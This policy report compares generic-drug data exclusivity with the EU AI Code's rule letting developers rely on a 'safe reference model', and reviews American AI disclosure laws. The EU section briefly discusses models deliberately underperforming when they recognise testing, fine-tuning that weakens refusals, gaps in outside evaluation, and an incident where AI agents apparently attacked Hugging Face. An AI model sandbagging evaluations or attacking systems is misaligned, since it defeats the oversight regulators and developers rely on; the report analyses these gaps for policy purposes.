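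A compensation right would not remove this incentive, because generic makers pay only for drugs that regulators have approved. Public trials could remove it, but a government would then have to choose which drugs to test and pay for the failures. Reichman suggests that companies share the costs and governments introduce the system in stages.

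## Trade agreements that spread data exclusivity

Many developing countries have data exclusivity because they accepted it in trade talks with the United States or the European Union. For drugs, it usually lasts five years. World trade rules already required some protection for test data, but governments disagree about whether those rules stop a regulator from relying on an originator's trials to approve a generic, or only stop competitors from misusing the data.

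### What Article 39.3 requires

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must follow its 1994 agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. Article 39.3 covers undisclosed test data that companies must submit to get approval for a drug or farm chemical, if the product uses a new chemical entity and the data took considerable effort to produce. A government must protect such data against "unfair commercial use", which TRIPS does not define. It must also keep the data confidential, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or the government has taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use.

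American trade officials have said that the article entitles originators to a period in which regulators may not rely on their data. The European Commission called exclusivity the most effective way to comply, according to *Negotiating Health and Autonomy* (De Menezes, Paranhos and colleagues, 2024). That wording allows for other ways to comply, although the Commission also said that regulators should wait a reasonable period before relying on the data.

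Diependaele and colleagues object that a regulator who consults a file makes no commercial use of it. A generic maker would use the file commercially only if it submitted a copy itself. Article 39 also refers to an older treaty, the Paris Convention, which defines unfair competition as dishonest business conduct, such as making false claims.

One argument for the American reading is that Article 39.3 has a separate duty of confidentiality, so the ban on unfair commercial use ought to add something. If regulators may rely on the data freely, the ban covers little more than stolen or leaked files. But the history of the talks supports the narrower reading. Buick (2019) notes in a doctoral thesis that negotiators rejected proposals to require exclusivity. India led the opposition, according to the legal article *The 13th Round*. Opposing countries argued that exclusivity was not intellectual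 property, would harm their generic drug industries and would make it harder to supply medicines to everyone.

No WTO ruling has settled the question. The United States raised it in a dispute with Argentina, but the two countries did not resolve their disagreement and had reported no further steps since 2002, according to a presentation published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

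Article 39.3 protects only undisclosed data, so a company may lose that protection when a regulator publishes the company's trial reports, as the European Medicines Agency does. Diependaele and colleagues think this is one reason companies want exclusivity, which lasts even if the data become public.

### From a vague duty to fixed periods

Trade agreements replaced the vague phrase with specific periods. Diependaele and colleagues describe how the American terms became stricter.

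| Agreement | What it required |
|---|---|
| North American Free Trade Agreement, 1994 | No reliance without permission for a reasonable period, normally at least five years |
| United States and Chile, 2004 | At least five years for drugs and ten for farm chemicals, counted from approval |
| United States and Singapore, 2004 | Exclusivity for all approvals, not only those of new chemical entities |
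| United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic (CAFTA), 2004 | Exclusivity even if the regulator relies only on an approval in another country |

A small country's regulator may approve a drug because a larger country has approved it, without examining any trials itself. CAFTA also bars generic makers from relying on a foreign approval in this way. Citizens Trade Campaign's *CAFTA and Access to Medicines* (2011) explains that an originator can wait up to five years before registering its drug in Guatemala and then receive five more years of protection. The medical charity MSF warned that patients might have no version of a drug during the wait, because the rule could block generics even if the originator did not sell there.

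Suppose the FDA approves velotrine, the hypothetical drug with no patent, on 1 March 2030. American generic makers may apply on 1 March 2035 and start selling a year later. If the originator registers velotrine in Guatemala on 1 March 2035, generic makers there may not apply until 1 March 2040. Guatemalans would get the generic in 2041, five years after Americans.

Outside trade talks, the United States also puts pressure on countries through its trade representative's annual list of those whose intellectual property rules it considers inadequate. De Menezes and colleagues found that data exclusivity was an issue for about 80% of the countries in the list's most serious category between 2010 and 2020. According to the health policy group CPATH, Guatemala reversed its data exclusivity law five times between 1999 and 2005 because of pressure from drug companies and American officials on one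 side and patients' groups on the other.

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asia-Pacific trade agreement that De Menezes and colleagues describe as led by China, does not include data exclusivity and only refers back to TRIPS.

### Jordan, Guatemala and Colombia

Jordan accepted data exclusivity when it joined the WTO in 2000, and signed a trade agreement with the United States soon afterwards. Oxfam's *All Costs, No Benefits* attributed a sharp rise in medicine prices partly to the new rules. Its journal version reported that data exclusivity delayed generic competition for 79% of the medicines that multinational companies launched between 2002 and mid-2006. Prices rose by 20% over that period.

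The 79% figure separates the effect of exclusivity from that of patents fairly well, because it comes from 103 medicines that had no patent in Jordan. But it does not show that a generic maker would otherwise have launched a copy of each one so soon. The 20% price rise is weaker evidence of exclusivity's effect, because Jordan had strengthened several intellectual property rules at once.

Alawi and Alabbadi (2015), in *Investigating the Effect of Data Exclusivity on the Pharmaceutical Sector in Jordan*, reported a much lower figure. They studied 140 medicines for chronic diseases between 2004 and 2010 and found that at least 16% had no generic competitor because of data exclusivity. The two results are compatible because Oxfam counted only new medicines without patents, while Alawi and Alabbadi included many old ones that had never had exclusivity or already had generics.

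In their data, generics also often seem to arrive late for other reasons. Thirteen of the 140 medicines gained a generic competitor in government tenders during the study. For 12 of them, this happened at least seven years after the original was registered, so five years of exclusivity would have ended at least two years earlier. Lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug registered in 1994, had no generic competitor until 2006. Once generics arrive, the savings can be large. The government paid 0.373 dinars for a daily dose of the blood pressure drug valsartan in 2004 and 0.023 dinars in 2010, a fall of 94%.

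Intellectual Property Watch's *Access to Medicines and Intellectual Property in Jordan* (2012) reports an estimate that late generics cost private buyers about $18 million a year. That figure includes the effects of all of Jordan's stricter rules, including those on patents.

*The Central America Free Trade Agreement* (Shaffer and Brenner 2009) examined the availability of particular drugs in Guatemala. It found that the CAFTA rules had reduced access to some generics already on sale and delayed others. Some of the protected drugs would face generic competition in the United States sooner than in Guatemala. Following individual drugs makes it easier to see which rule blocked a generic, but the study covered only certain drugs, and its main finding combines the effects of data exclusivity and patents.

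De Menezes and colleagues cite a 2012 study which estimated that ten years of data exclusivity had increased Colombia's public spending on medicines by a total of about $396 million. Most of those years came before Colombia's 2011 agreement with the United States, so the agreement's other rules cannot explain much of the increase. But the estimate depends on assumptions about which generics would have entered the market without exclusivity, when, and at what price.

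Forecasts for other countries require even more assumptions. In one forecast for Brazil, cited in a review by De Menezes and colleagues, five years of exclusivity would add $447 million (about $13 million a year) to spending on HIV drugs between 2015 and 2050, and eight years would add $684 million. The review, published by an organisation of developing countries, found almost no studies of what actually happened after a country adopted exclusivity.

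### Import prices across many countries

Palmedo (2021), in *Evaluating the Impact of Data Exclusivity on the Price per Kilogram*, used customs records from 1996 to 2010 to compare what 42 countries paid for eight classes of imported medicine. He adjusted the price per kilogram for each country's wealth and the quantity it bought. Prices rose 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points a year faster in countries with data exclusivity. In one version of the analysis, they rose 7.6% a year with exclusivity and 3.9% without it. At those rates, prices would rise 200% over 15 years rather than 78%.

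Palmedo warns that these results do not prove exclusivity raised prices. Customs records do not distinguish brands from generics and leave out medicines made locally. Guatemala introduced data exclusivity in 2006 along with longer patents, broader rules on what companies could patent, and a link between patents and drug approval. Some countries may also have passed exclusivity laws without enforcing them.

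The average price per kilogram can also rise because a country buys newer medicines. The gap was especially large for insulin, where a switch from older to newer products could raise the average even if no individual price changed. If exclusivity encouraged companies to launch new drugs sooner, part of the increase would reflect a benefit to patients.

*Evaluating the Impact of Data Exclusivity on the Price of Pharmaceutical Imports* (Palmedo, 2023) used a stronger design. It compared changes in import prices in 16 countries that adopted exclusivity under trade agreements with those in six countries that did not, which removes any constant difference between the two groups. Between 1996 and 2014, prices were 14% to 20% higher on average in the countries with exclusivity. The first statistically significant difference appeared seven years after adoption.

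The delay makes sense because exclusivity applies only to drugs approved after the law takes effect. The delay also makes longer patents an unlikely cause, since an extension matters only when the original term runs out. But other rules in the same agreements, such as the link between patents and drug approval, can take effect as early as exclusivity does.

The estimate that prices were 175% to 210% higher nine years after adoption is harder to believe. If generics cost a tenth as much as originals, exclusivity alone could raise average prices by 175% only if about 70% of spending went to drugs introduced since the law that would otherwise have had generics. That share seems far too high for nine years. The direction of the effect is credible, but its size probably also reflects other causes or the small number of countries in the comparison.

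### What a small country pays

Suppose a country accounts for 0.5% of velotrine's world sales. Each year 400 of its patients buy the drug at $1,100, while 500 would buy a generic at $100. Without data exclusivity, generics arrive after one year. With five years of exclusivity and a year for review, they arrive after six.

| Over six years | Without exclusivity | With exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| The country's spending on velotrine | $690,000 | $2.64 million |
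| Courses of treatment | 2,900 | 2,400 |
| The originator's earnings above production cost | $400,000 | $2.4 million |

The country spends almost four times as much and treats fewer patients. The originator gains $2 million, or 0.5% of the $400 million its trials cost. At a required return of 10% a year, the gain is worth about $1.4 million on the day of approval. It can affect the decision to run trials only if the company would otherwise expect to fall short of its costs by less than $1.4 million. The gain is even smaller if the originator launches in the country several years later than elsewhere.

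Diependaele and colleagues cite evidence that stronger patents in America's trading partners had no significant effect on innovation in the United States, whose own market was large enough to pay for research. They also doubt that exclusivity would lead to more research on diseases of the poor, because the patients could not afford the resulting drugs.

Forty countries like this one, however, would together make up a fifth of velotrine's sales, and exclusivity in all of them would bring in an extra $80 million. That could persuade a company to run trials that would otherwise lose money. But each country would still be better off if the other 39 granted exclusivity and it did not. Each country bears the whole cost of its own law, while nearly all the benefit of any new drug goes to patients elsewhere.

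The drug industry also argues that exclusivity brings existing drugs to a country sooner. If registering and marketing velotrine there cost $600,000, the originator would lose money with one year of sales but profit from six. Jordan's drug regulator expects exclusivity to have this effect, according to a submission by Obaidat. Oxfam found that companies launched only a fraction as many new drugs in Jordan as in the United States and Europe, but Jordan might have had even fewer without exclusivity. A country could also get the drug from a generic maker if its law allowed reliance on a foreign approval, a route that CAFTA closed.

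### Does a company own its test results?

Drug companies argue that trial results belong to them as much as their factories do, because they paid for both. Diependaele and colleagues reply that people traditionally could not own knowledge. Copyright protects the wording of a trial report, but not the fact that the drug works. If a trial shows that velotrine is safe and effective, everyone knows that an equivalent copy is too.

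A company can still use its trial results after a regulator relies on them to approve a generic, but it could not use a factory that a rival had taken over. Losing sales to the generic does not show that the company has lost property, because it would also lose sales to a better drug and it does not own its customers.

Monsanto's case over pesticide data showed that test data can sometimes be property, but Monsanto still could not forbid all reliance on its data. Diependaele and colleagues add that even a patent owner cannot always stop others from using its invention, because governments can issue compulsory licences. Owning test data therefore does not necessarily give a company the right to keep every generic off the market.

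Diependaele and colleagues also answer the complaint that reliance is unfair by arguing that patents already limit competition to reward the originator's investment. This is a good answer for a patented drug, but not for velotrine. It also seems reasonable to ask a country that benefits from trials to help pay for them if it can afford to.

If the country in the example contributed in proportion to its share of sales, it would owe $2 million, the same amount the originator gains from exclusivity. If the country paid this from taxes, generics could enter after one year and patients would get 500 more courses of treatment. Fairness between companies therefore does not require exclusivity. Diependaele and colleagues do not accept that generic makers necessarily owe even compensation. Their case is strong for the poorest countries, whose patients need the money more than the originator does.

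### Exceptions for emergencies

Armouti (2020) points out that data exclusivity can delay cheap generics in developing countries even after a government has issued a compulsory licence. The government therefore also needs a waiver of data exclusivity, like the one in the EU's reform.

The EU's 2012 agreement with Peru and Colombia requires five years of exclusivity for drugs but permits exceptions for the public interest and national emergencies. In 2007, the United States also softened the terms of its agreements with Peru, Colombia and Panama, in an effort led by the congressmen Charles Rangel and Sander Levin. Oxfam America's *Pull Back on Stringent Intellectual Property Rules in Trade Deals Encouraging* reports that drug companies lobbied against the changes, arguing that they would make it harder to get medicines to developing countries. According to Diependaele and colleagues, the revised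 agreement with Peru no longer required exclusivity when a regulator relied on a foreign approval. The later agreements with Colombia and Panama limited exclusivity to new chemical entities whose data took considerable effort to produce.

A data exclusivity waiver that depends on a compulsory licence cannot apply to an unpatented drug, because there is no patent to license. If an epidemic made velotrine essential, a government would need a separate public health exception like the one in the EU's agreement with Peru and Colombia.

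Regulators can also shorten the ordinary wait for generics without a waiver. Obaidat reports that Jordan's regulator accepts generic applications during the last year of exclusivity, so that it can finish more of the review before the period ends. In the small country that buys velotrine, if generics arrived a year earlier, the 400 existing buyers would together save $400,000 and another 100 patients could have the drug.

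## The EU code that lets AI developers rely on another model's safety evidence

In the European Union, developers of the most capable AI models can already rely on an earlier model's safety evidence, much as generic drug makers rely on the original drug's. A developer that can show its new model is about as safe as the earlier one can skip outside testing and some reporting, without waiting or paying anyone. But it has to know so much about the earlier model that it will usually have to pick one of its own.

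### What the Code asks of developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that the most advanced models could cause. The duty currently applies to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act leaves unclear what the duty involves in practice. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives the details.

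Signing the Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) appeared in January. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

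Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety duties. Before releasing a model, a signatory must examine at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large groups or powerful people

For each risk, the developer describes how the harm might happen, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model if the developer can find qualified ones. They need enough time, at least 20 business days for most risks, and may need a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

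The developer must normally send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report includes the test results and the developer's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, unlike a drug company, which needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug. After release, the developer has to monitor the model, report serious incidents and keep the report up to date.

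### What makes a model a safe reference

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The earlier model must meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before 10 July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The developer of the new model knows enough about the earlier model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards.
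- There is no other good reason to think the earlier model's risks are unacceptable.

The first condition lets some models serve as references even though nobody has produced the evidence that the Code now requires. Old colchicine tablets had a similar status, since they were sold for decades without FDA approval. A record of use without disaster is some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence for an AI model than for a pill, because people keep connecting models to new tools and finding new uses for them.

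An older model may also be safe only because of its safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for company safety policies, notes that Anthropic took precautions with Claude Opus 4 because the model might have been able to help amateurs make biological weapons. Claude Opus 4's release date of May 2025 would allow it to serve as a reference, but a new model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards would fail the comparison.

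### What makes another model similarly safe

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own, and its developer has to check them separately for each risk:

- The developer does not foresee a materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), within a negligible margin of error.
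- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

The developer may ignore a small gain in ability if the gain adds no material risk. A developer that is unsure about the measurements or the reference model must allow a wide enough safety margin.

Small gains could add up if each new model served as the reference for the next. After five gains of two percentage points, the last model would be ten points better than the first, though no single comparison would look worrying. The Code appears to prevent this, because a reference model released after July 2025 must have gone through the full assessment, which rules out models that went through only part of it.

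### Which duties fall away

| Part of the Code | What the developer may skip |
|---|---|
| Appendix 3.5 | Tests by outside evaluators before release, for the risks on which the model is similarly safe |
| Measure 3.5 | Free access for outside evaluators after release, for the same risks |
| Measure 7.6 | Six-monthly updates of the Model Report, if the model is similarly safe on every risk |
| Measure 10.2 | Publishing a summary of the Model Report |

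A developer also does not have to publish a summary of its general safety policy if all its models are similarly safe. The Code does not explicitly state whether a model must qualify as similarly safe on every risk before its developer can withhold the report summary. It probably must, because otherwise the public could get no summary for a model that is much more dangerous than its reference in one respect.

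If advertising for evaluators would take 20 business days and their testing another 20, a developer that skips both steps saves eight weeks. This also frees evaluators to test the most dangerous models. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that there may be too few qualified evaluators.

This removes an independent check on the developer's own judgement. That check is already imperfect, because evaluators who want access to future models may hesitate to criticise the companies that grant it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators usually get limited access, information and time, so they can miss dangerous abilities. These weaknesses make outside tests less informative, but they do not make a developer's own tests a good substitute.

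It is less clear how much a developer can cut back its own testing. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, said that a developer would have very few specific things to do for a similarly safe model. METR's template also allows lighter evaluations that confirm the model stays within established limits. But none of the four exemptions covers the developer's own tests. The best argument for lighter testing is that the Code calls for assessment proportionate to the risk and refers to "reduced" as well as exempted parts of the process. On a strict reading, the developer still has to test the new model thoroughly and may skip only the tests by outsiders.

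Whichever work it skips, the developer must explain in the Model Report why both models meet the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the skipped work. It may have to act sooner if the reference model causes a serious incident, because under the Code an incident with a similar model can be a reason to update the report. A company relying on a competitor's model might not hear about the incident in time, since the competitor must report it to the authorities but doesn't have to tell other developers.

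### How it differs from a generic drug application

| | Generic drug in the United States | Similarly safe AI model in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Test of similarity | Same active ingredient, and it behaves the same way in the body | No new way to cause harm, no higher benchmark scores and no known difference that adds material risk |
| Access to the original evidence | Unnecessary, because the regulator has the file | The developer must know the reference model well |
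| Waiting period | Usually five years before applying | None |
| Payment to the first company | None | None |
| Who judges the similarity | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which must justify its judgement to the AI Office |
| What the follow-on company avoids | Nearly all clinical trials | Outside tests and some reporting |

A generic has to match the original drug, but an AI model may be much less capable than its reference model because the two are compared only on how dangerous they are.

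A developer claiming the exemption from outside testing judges the similarity between the two models itself and can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) makes the exemption sound stricter than it is by describing it as covering a model "already proven comparably safe".

The Code gives the first developer no payment, no period of exclusivity and no right to be told when another company uses its model as a reference. But the first developer loses much less than the originator of a drug does. A generic maker could not enter the market without relying on the originator's trials, whereas a rival AI developer can release its model either way, and using the reference model saves it only some testing and paperwork.

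### Whose models a developer can use

The Code lets developers rely on other companies' models, but makes this hard to do. It presumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, but presumes the same for another company's model only if the developer has all the information needed for the full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves). Anthropic and OpenAI do not share this information about their main models with each other.

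Secrecy therefore protects an AI developer better than it protects a drug company, whose regulator can use the secret file to approve a generic. The AI Office may hold a complete report on the reference model, but this does not help a rival, which must have its own knowledge of the model. The first developer can prevent most reliance indefinitely by disclosing nothing.

It could also sell the information. Samwald and colleagues encourage companies to share evaluation methods and make agreements about safety information, and nothing in the chapter stops them from charging. A developer with partial information could argue that it knows enough, because the Code does not say that parameters are always necessary. It would then need a wider safety margin and would probably struggle to rule out dangerous differences in a model it could use only through an online service.

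Developers may be unable to rely on even an openly released model. Anyone can download its parameters, but METR's template treats parameters as sufficient only together with details of the training, which many companies do not publish. An open model released after July 2025 must also have undergone the Code's assessment. Meta and the Chinese developers, who have released many of the best-known open models, have not promised to carry it out. Another company might assess such a model itself, but this would save effort only if it planned to release several similar models.

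That leaves open models from before July 2025, open models from signatories and, above all, a developer's own models. Campos gives the example of Anthropic's Claude family, in which Opus is larger than Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it can spend most of its effort on Opus.

Competitors pay nothing, but the first developer still benefits from its evidence because one full assessment can reduce the work on several of its later models. This favours companies with many related models. A small company whose only model is no more dangerous than Haiku may need a full outside evaluation, while Anthropic may not need one for Haiku. The Code lets small companies write shorter reports and ask the AI Office for help, but it does not let them rely on Anthropic's evidence.

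A separate rule makes comparisons with other companies' models much easier. It exempts a model from the Code's rules on preventing theft if the model is less capable than one anyone can download, because a thief would gain little that is not already free. The developer does not need to know how the downloadable model works or whether it is safe.

### One model that qualifies and one that fails

Suppose a signatory has completed a full assessment of Ostrel, a hypothetical large model, and then wants to release two more models. Ostrel Mini is smaller but has the same training data and safeguards. Ostrel Agent is the original model with further training on computer security and permission to run programs for hours without supervision.

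| Share of benchmark tasks solved | Ostrel | Ostrel Mini | Ostrel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | 48% | 31% | 63% |
| Virology questions | 42% | 29% | 42% |
| AI research projects | 35% | 18% | 44% |
| Persuasion | 40% | 33% | 40% |

Ostrel Mini scores lower on every benchmark. If the developer finds no new way for the model to cause harm and the safeguards work equally well, Ostrel Mini qualifies on all four risks. The developer can then release it without outside tests and need not publish a summary of its report. The developer still has to consider the risks, run its own tests and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

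Ostrel Agent does not qualify on cyberattacks, because its score is much higher and it could carry out an attack without a person directing it. It does not qualify on loss of control for similar reasons, so outside evaluators must test both risks. It might still qualify on weapons and manipulation, where its scores have not risen, but the developer would first have to consider whether long unsupervised work increases either risk. If Ostrel Agent is among the developer's most capable models on the market, the developer must also normally update the report every six months.

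Suppose a competitor builds a model with the same scores as Ostrel Mini. Ostrel's developer keeps that model's design secret, so the competitor cannot compare the two models properly. It has to arrange a full outside evaluation of its own model, which may be no more dangerous than Ostrel Mini.

### Do similar scores mean similar danger?

Bioequivalence gives regulators good reason to expect a generic to work like the original drug. AI developers have no comparable theory linking benchmark scores to harm, and METR's template warns that there is no clear mapping between them. A model might score well on virology questions and still be of little use to someone who lacks laboratory skills.

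Comparing two models does not require knowing how much harm a score of 48% represents. If Ostrel is safe enough and Ostrel Mini is worse at everything a criminal would want it to do, Ostrel Mini is probably safe enough too. This inference is strongest for a smaller model from the same family. It is weaker when the designs differ, because two models with the same score can have different strengths.

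Averages can hide such differences. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents benchmark results relevant to the Code and cautions that people may read too much into combined scores. It therefore shows which results are missing and other ways of combining the scores. Appendix 2 partly avoids the problem by requiring the new model to score no higher than the reference model on each relevant benchmark, so a lower score in persuasion cannot offset a higher one in hacking.

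Errors due to chance are harder to avoid. If the reference model can solve 50% of the kind of tasks in a 100-task benchmark and the new model can solve 55%, the new model will still score no higher about a quarter of the time, assuming the results on each task are independent. With many benchmarks, the opposite error becomes likely, and a model that is no more capable than the reference can appear to be more capable. On five such benchmarks, a model exactly as capable as the reference has only about a 4% chance of scoring no higher on all of them. The frequency of both errors therefore depends heavily on what margin of error the AI Office accepts as "negligible".

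Scores also depend on the testers' effort and tools. Suppose a developer reports that its reference model solves 70% of hacking tasks with the developer's private tools, but the model would solve only 50% with public ones. A competitor's model that solves 60% with public tools would look ten points less capable, though it is ten points more capable when both use public tools. This could easily happen. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results Anthropic reported for these models, partly because the results depend on internal test tools and large amounts of computing power. Simula adds that such practices are common in the industry. A developer comparing two of its own models can avoid the problem by testing both in the same way.

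A model may also do badly on purpose if it recognises it is being tested. Campos thinks this ability could drastically reduce the value of evaluations. The Code requires developers to use methods that limit such deception, but a lightweight benchmark is poorly suited to detecting it, and Appendix 2 rewards a low score.

Benchmarks of ability are also poor evidence of how well safeguards work. Suppose Ostrel refuses 98% of requests for help with an attack, while Ostrel Mini, because it is smaller, refuses only 85%. If their success rates on the requests they accept match their hacking scores, Ostrel would give useful help with about 1% of all requests and Ostrel Mini with almost 5%, which would make the less capable model nearly five times as dangerous.

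The developer could not ignore this difference once it knew about it. But Appendix 2 covers only known differences, so a developer that never tested Ostrel Mini's refusals might miss the problem. This is a strong reason to prefer the strict reading of the Code, which still requires the developer's own tests, including tests of its safeguards. If lighter benchmarks could replace those tests, a model with worse safeguards could be treated as similarly safe.

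Further training, known as fine-tuning, raises the same difficulty because it can weaken a model's refusals without changing its scores on virology or hacking. The Code therefore tells developers to check whether their safeguards survive attempts to remove them through fine-tuning. It also lists further training, new tools and more computing power as changes that may make an earlier assessment outdated. A developer must finish a new assessment before releasing a deliberate change that undermines its earlier reasons for calling the risks acceptable.

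Some safeguards carry over to a modified model better than others. METR suggests removing dangerous chemical and biological material from the training data, and cites *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper which argues that this makes open models' safeguards resistant to tampering. A model that never learned the material has less to reveal after fine-tuning than one that learned it and was trained to refuse. METR nevertheless considers identity checks for some customers, because their fine-tuning data could substantially increase a model's chemical and biological abilities.

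Evidence about what a model can do should therefore apply fairly well to a smaller model from the same family, but evidence that its safeguards work needs to be checked again. Neither kind of evidence applies reliably to a version with substantial new training or tools.

### Use and enforcement so far

It is not known whether any signatory has used Appendix 2. A company could do so without any public record, because it sends its justification to the AI Office and does not need to publish a summary for a similarly safe model. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to tell that a developer skipped an evaluation or to check whether the comparison was sound.

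Anthropic had a natural opportunity to use the provision in autumn 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it describes as a faster and cheaper complement to Opus 5.5. Anthropic (2026) nevertheless published a summary and a system card, a longer document about the model's abilities and safety. It may still have claimed the exemption from outside testing, because a developer can use one exemption without using another.

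The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Campos had expected the office to start with discussions and increase the pressure gradually. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the office and signatories met on 17 July 2026 to discuss how to carry out specific measures. It remains uncertain how closely the office will check claims that a model is similarly safe.

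The AI Office can clarify the Code's concepts through guidance without rewriting the text. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says the Code will be reviewed at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Signatories would then have to decide whether to sign any revised version, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time.

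## Disclosure duties and trade secrets in American AI law

In the United States, a developer can release an AI model without a regulator's approval. California already requires the largest developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, and New York and Illinois will soon require this too. The developers receive no exclusive right in return, but they may redact trade secrets, so the details that would save a competitor the most money can stay private.

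### What developers publish now

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, often publish safety test results in a system card, also called a model card, when they release a new model. Even Elon Musk's xAI, which is challenging a different disclosure law in court, published one for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025.

Some developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, have also disclosed incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In August 2026, for example, OpenAI published a technical report on an attack that its agents had probably carried out on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

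Developers usually withhold what others would need to repeat their tests, as Simula found with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, complains more broadly in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), its court brief in the training-data case, that large technology companies control what the public can learn about how their AI systems work.

A system card for Ostrel, the hypothetical model from the discussion of the European code, might report that the model solved 48% of a set of hacking tasks. A competitor learns that such a model may be dangerous, but it cannot run the same test on its own model without the tasks, the software Ostrel was allowed to use and the number of attempts Ostrel had. The competitor still has to pay for its own tests, so the published score gives it little to free-ride on.

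### What three states require

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as major loss of life. According to DLA Piper (2025), the developer must review this framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", a term the law does not define, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

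A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can satisfy this duty, so California's law partly requires what companies already did.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company, normally every three months. These summaries and all incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Kilpatrick Townsend, 2025). The state may pass incident reports to the federal government and other agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but a competitor whose model has a reported flaw cannot demand to see them.

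New York's RAISE Act requires frontier AI developers to disclose how they reduce catastrophic risks but exempts trade secrets, according to *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, WXXI News reported in October 2026.

Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois Senate Democrats say that auditors will check every year whether a large developer has complied, and that the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditors' report.

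| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Main documents | Safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Account of how the developer reduces catastrophic risks | Safety framework, and reports of yearly outside audits |
| Deadline for telling the state about a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
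| Trade secrets | Developers may black them out | Exempt from disclosure | Developers publish redacted audit reports |

If Ostrel's developer discovers on 1 March 2028 that the model has broken into a customer's network, the developer must report this to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois shortens the deadline to 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public may learn much less. Illinois must publish a yearly summary of such incidents from 2029, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it will combine incidents, leave out names and protect trade secrets.

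### What developers may black out

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows a developer to make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must keep the full version for five years.

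Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. Suppose Ostrel's hacking tasks would save a competitor $2 million. The developer can remove them from its report if it has tried to keep them secret. The more money a piece of evidence would save competitors, the stronger the developer's case for exempting it from disclosure.

The developer must still be truthful about what it leaves in. Kilpatrick Townsend notes that California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Although the developer may hide the tasks, it may not claim that Ostrel failed them when it succeeded.

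Trade secrecy is also just one reason for redaction. An exclusive right might make a developer less afraid that a competitor will profit from its tests, but publishing tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would be no safer.

### xAI's challenge over training data

A separate California law, AB 2013, has no exemption for trade secrets. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their models' training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is and whether the developer cleaned it. The law applies to models released since the start of 2022.

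xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a short summary which it said gave away no secrets. It then asked the court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

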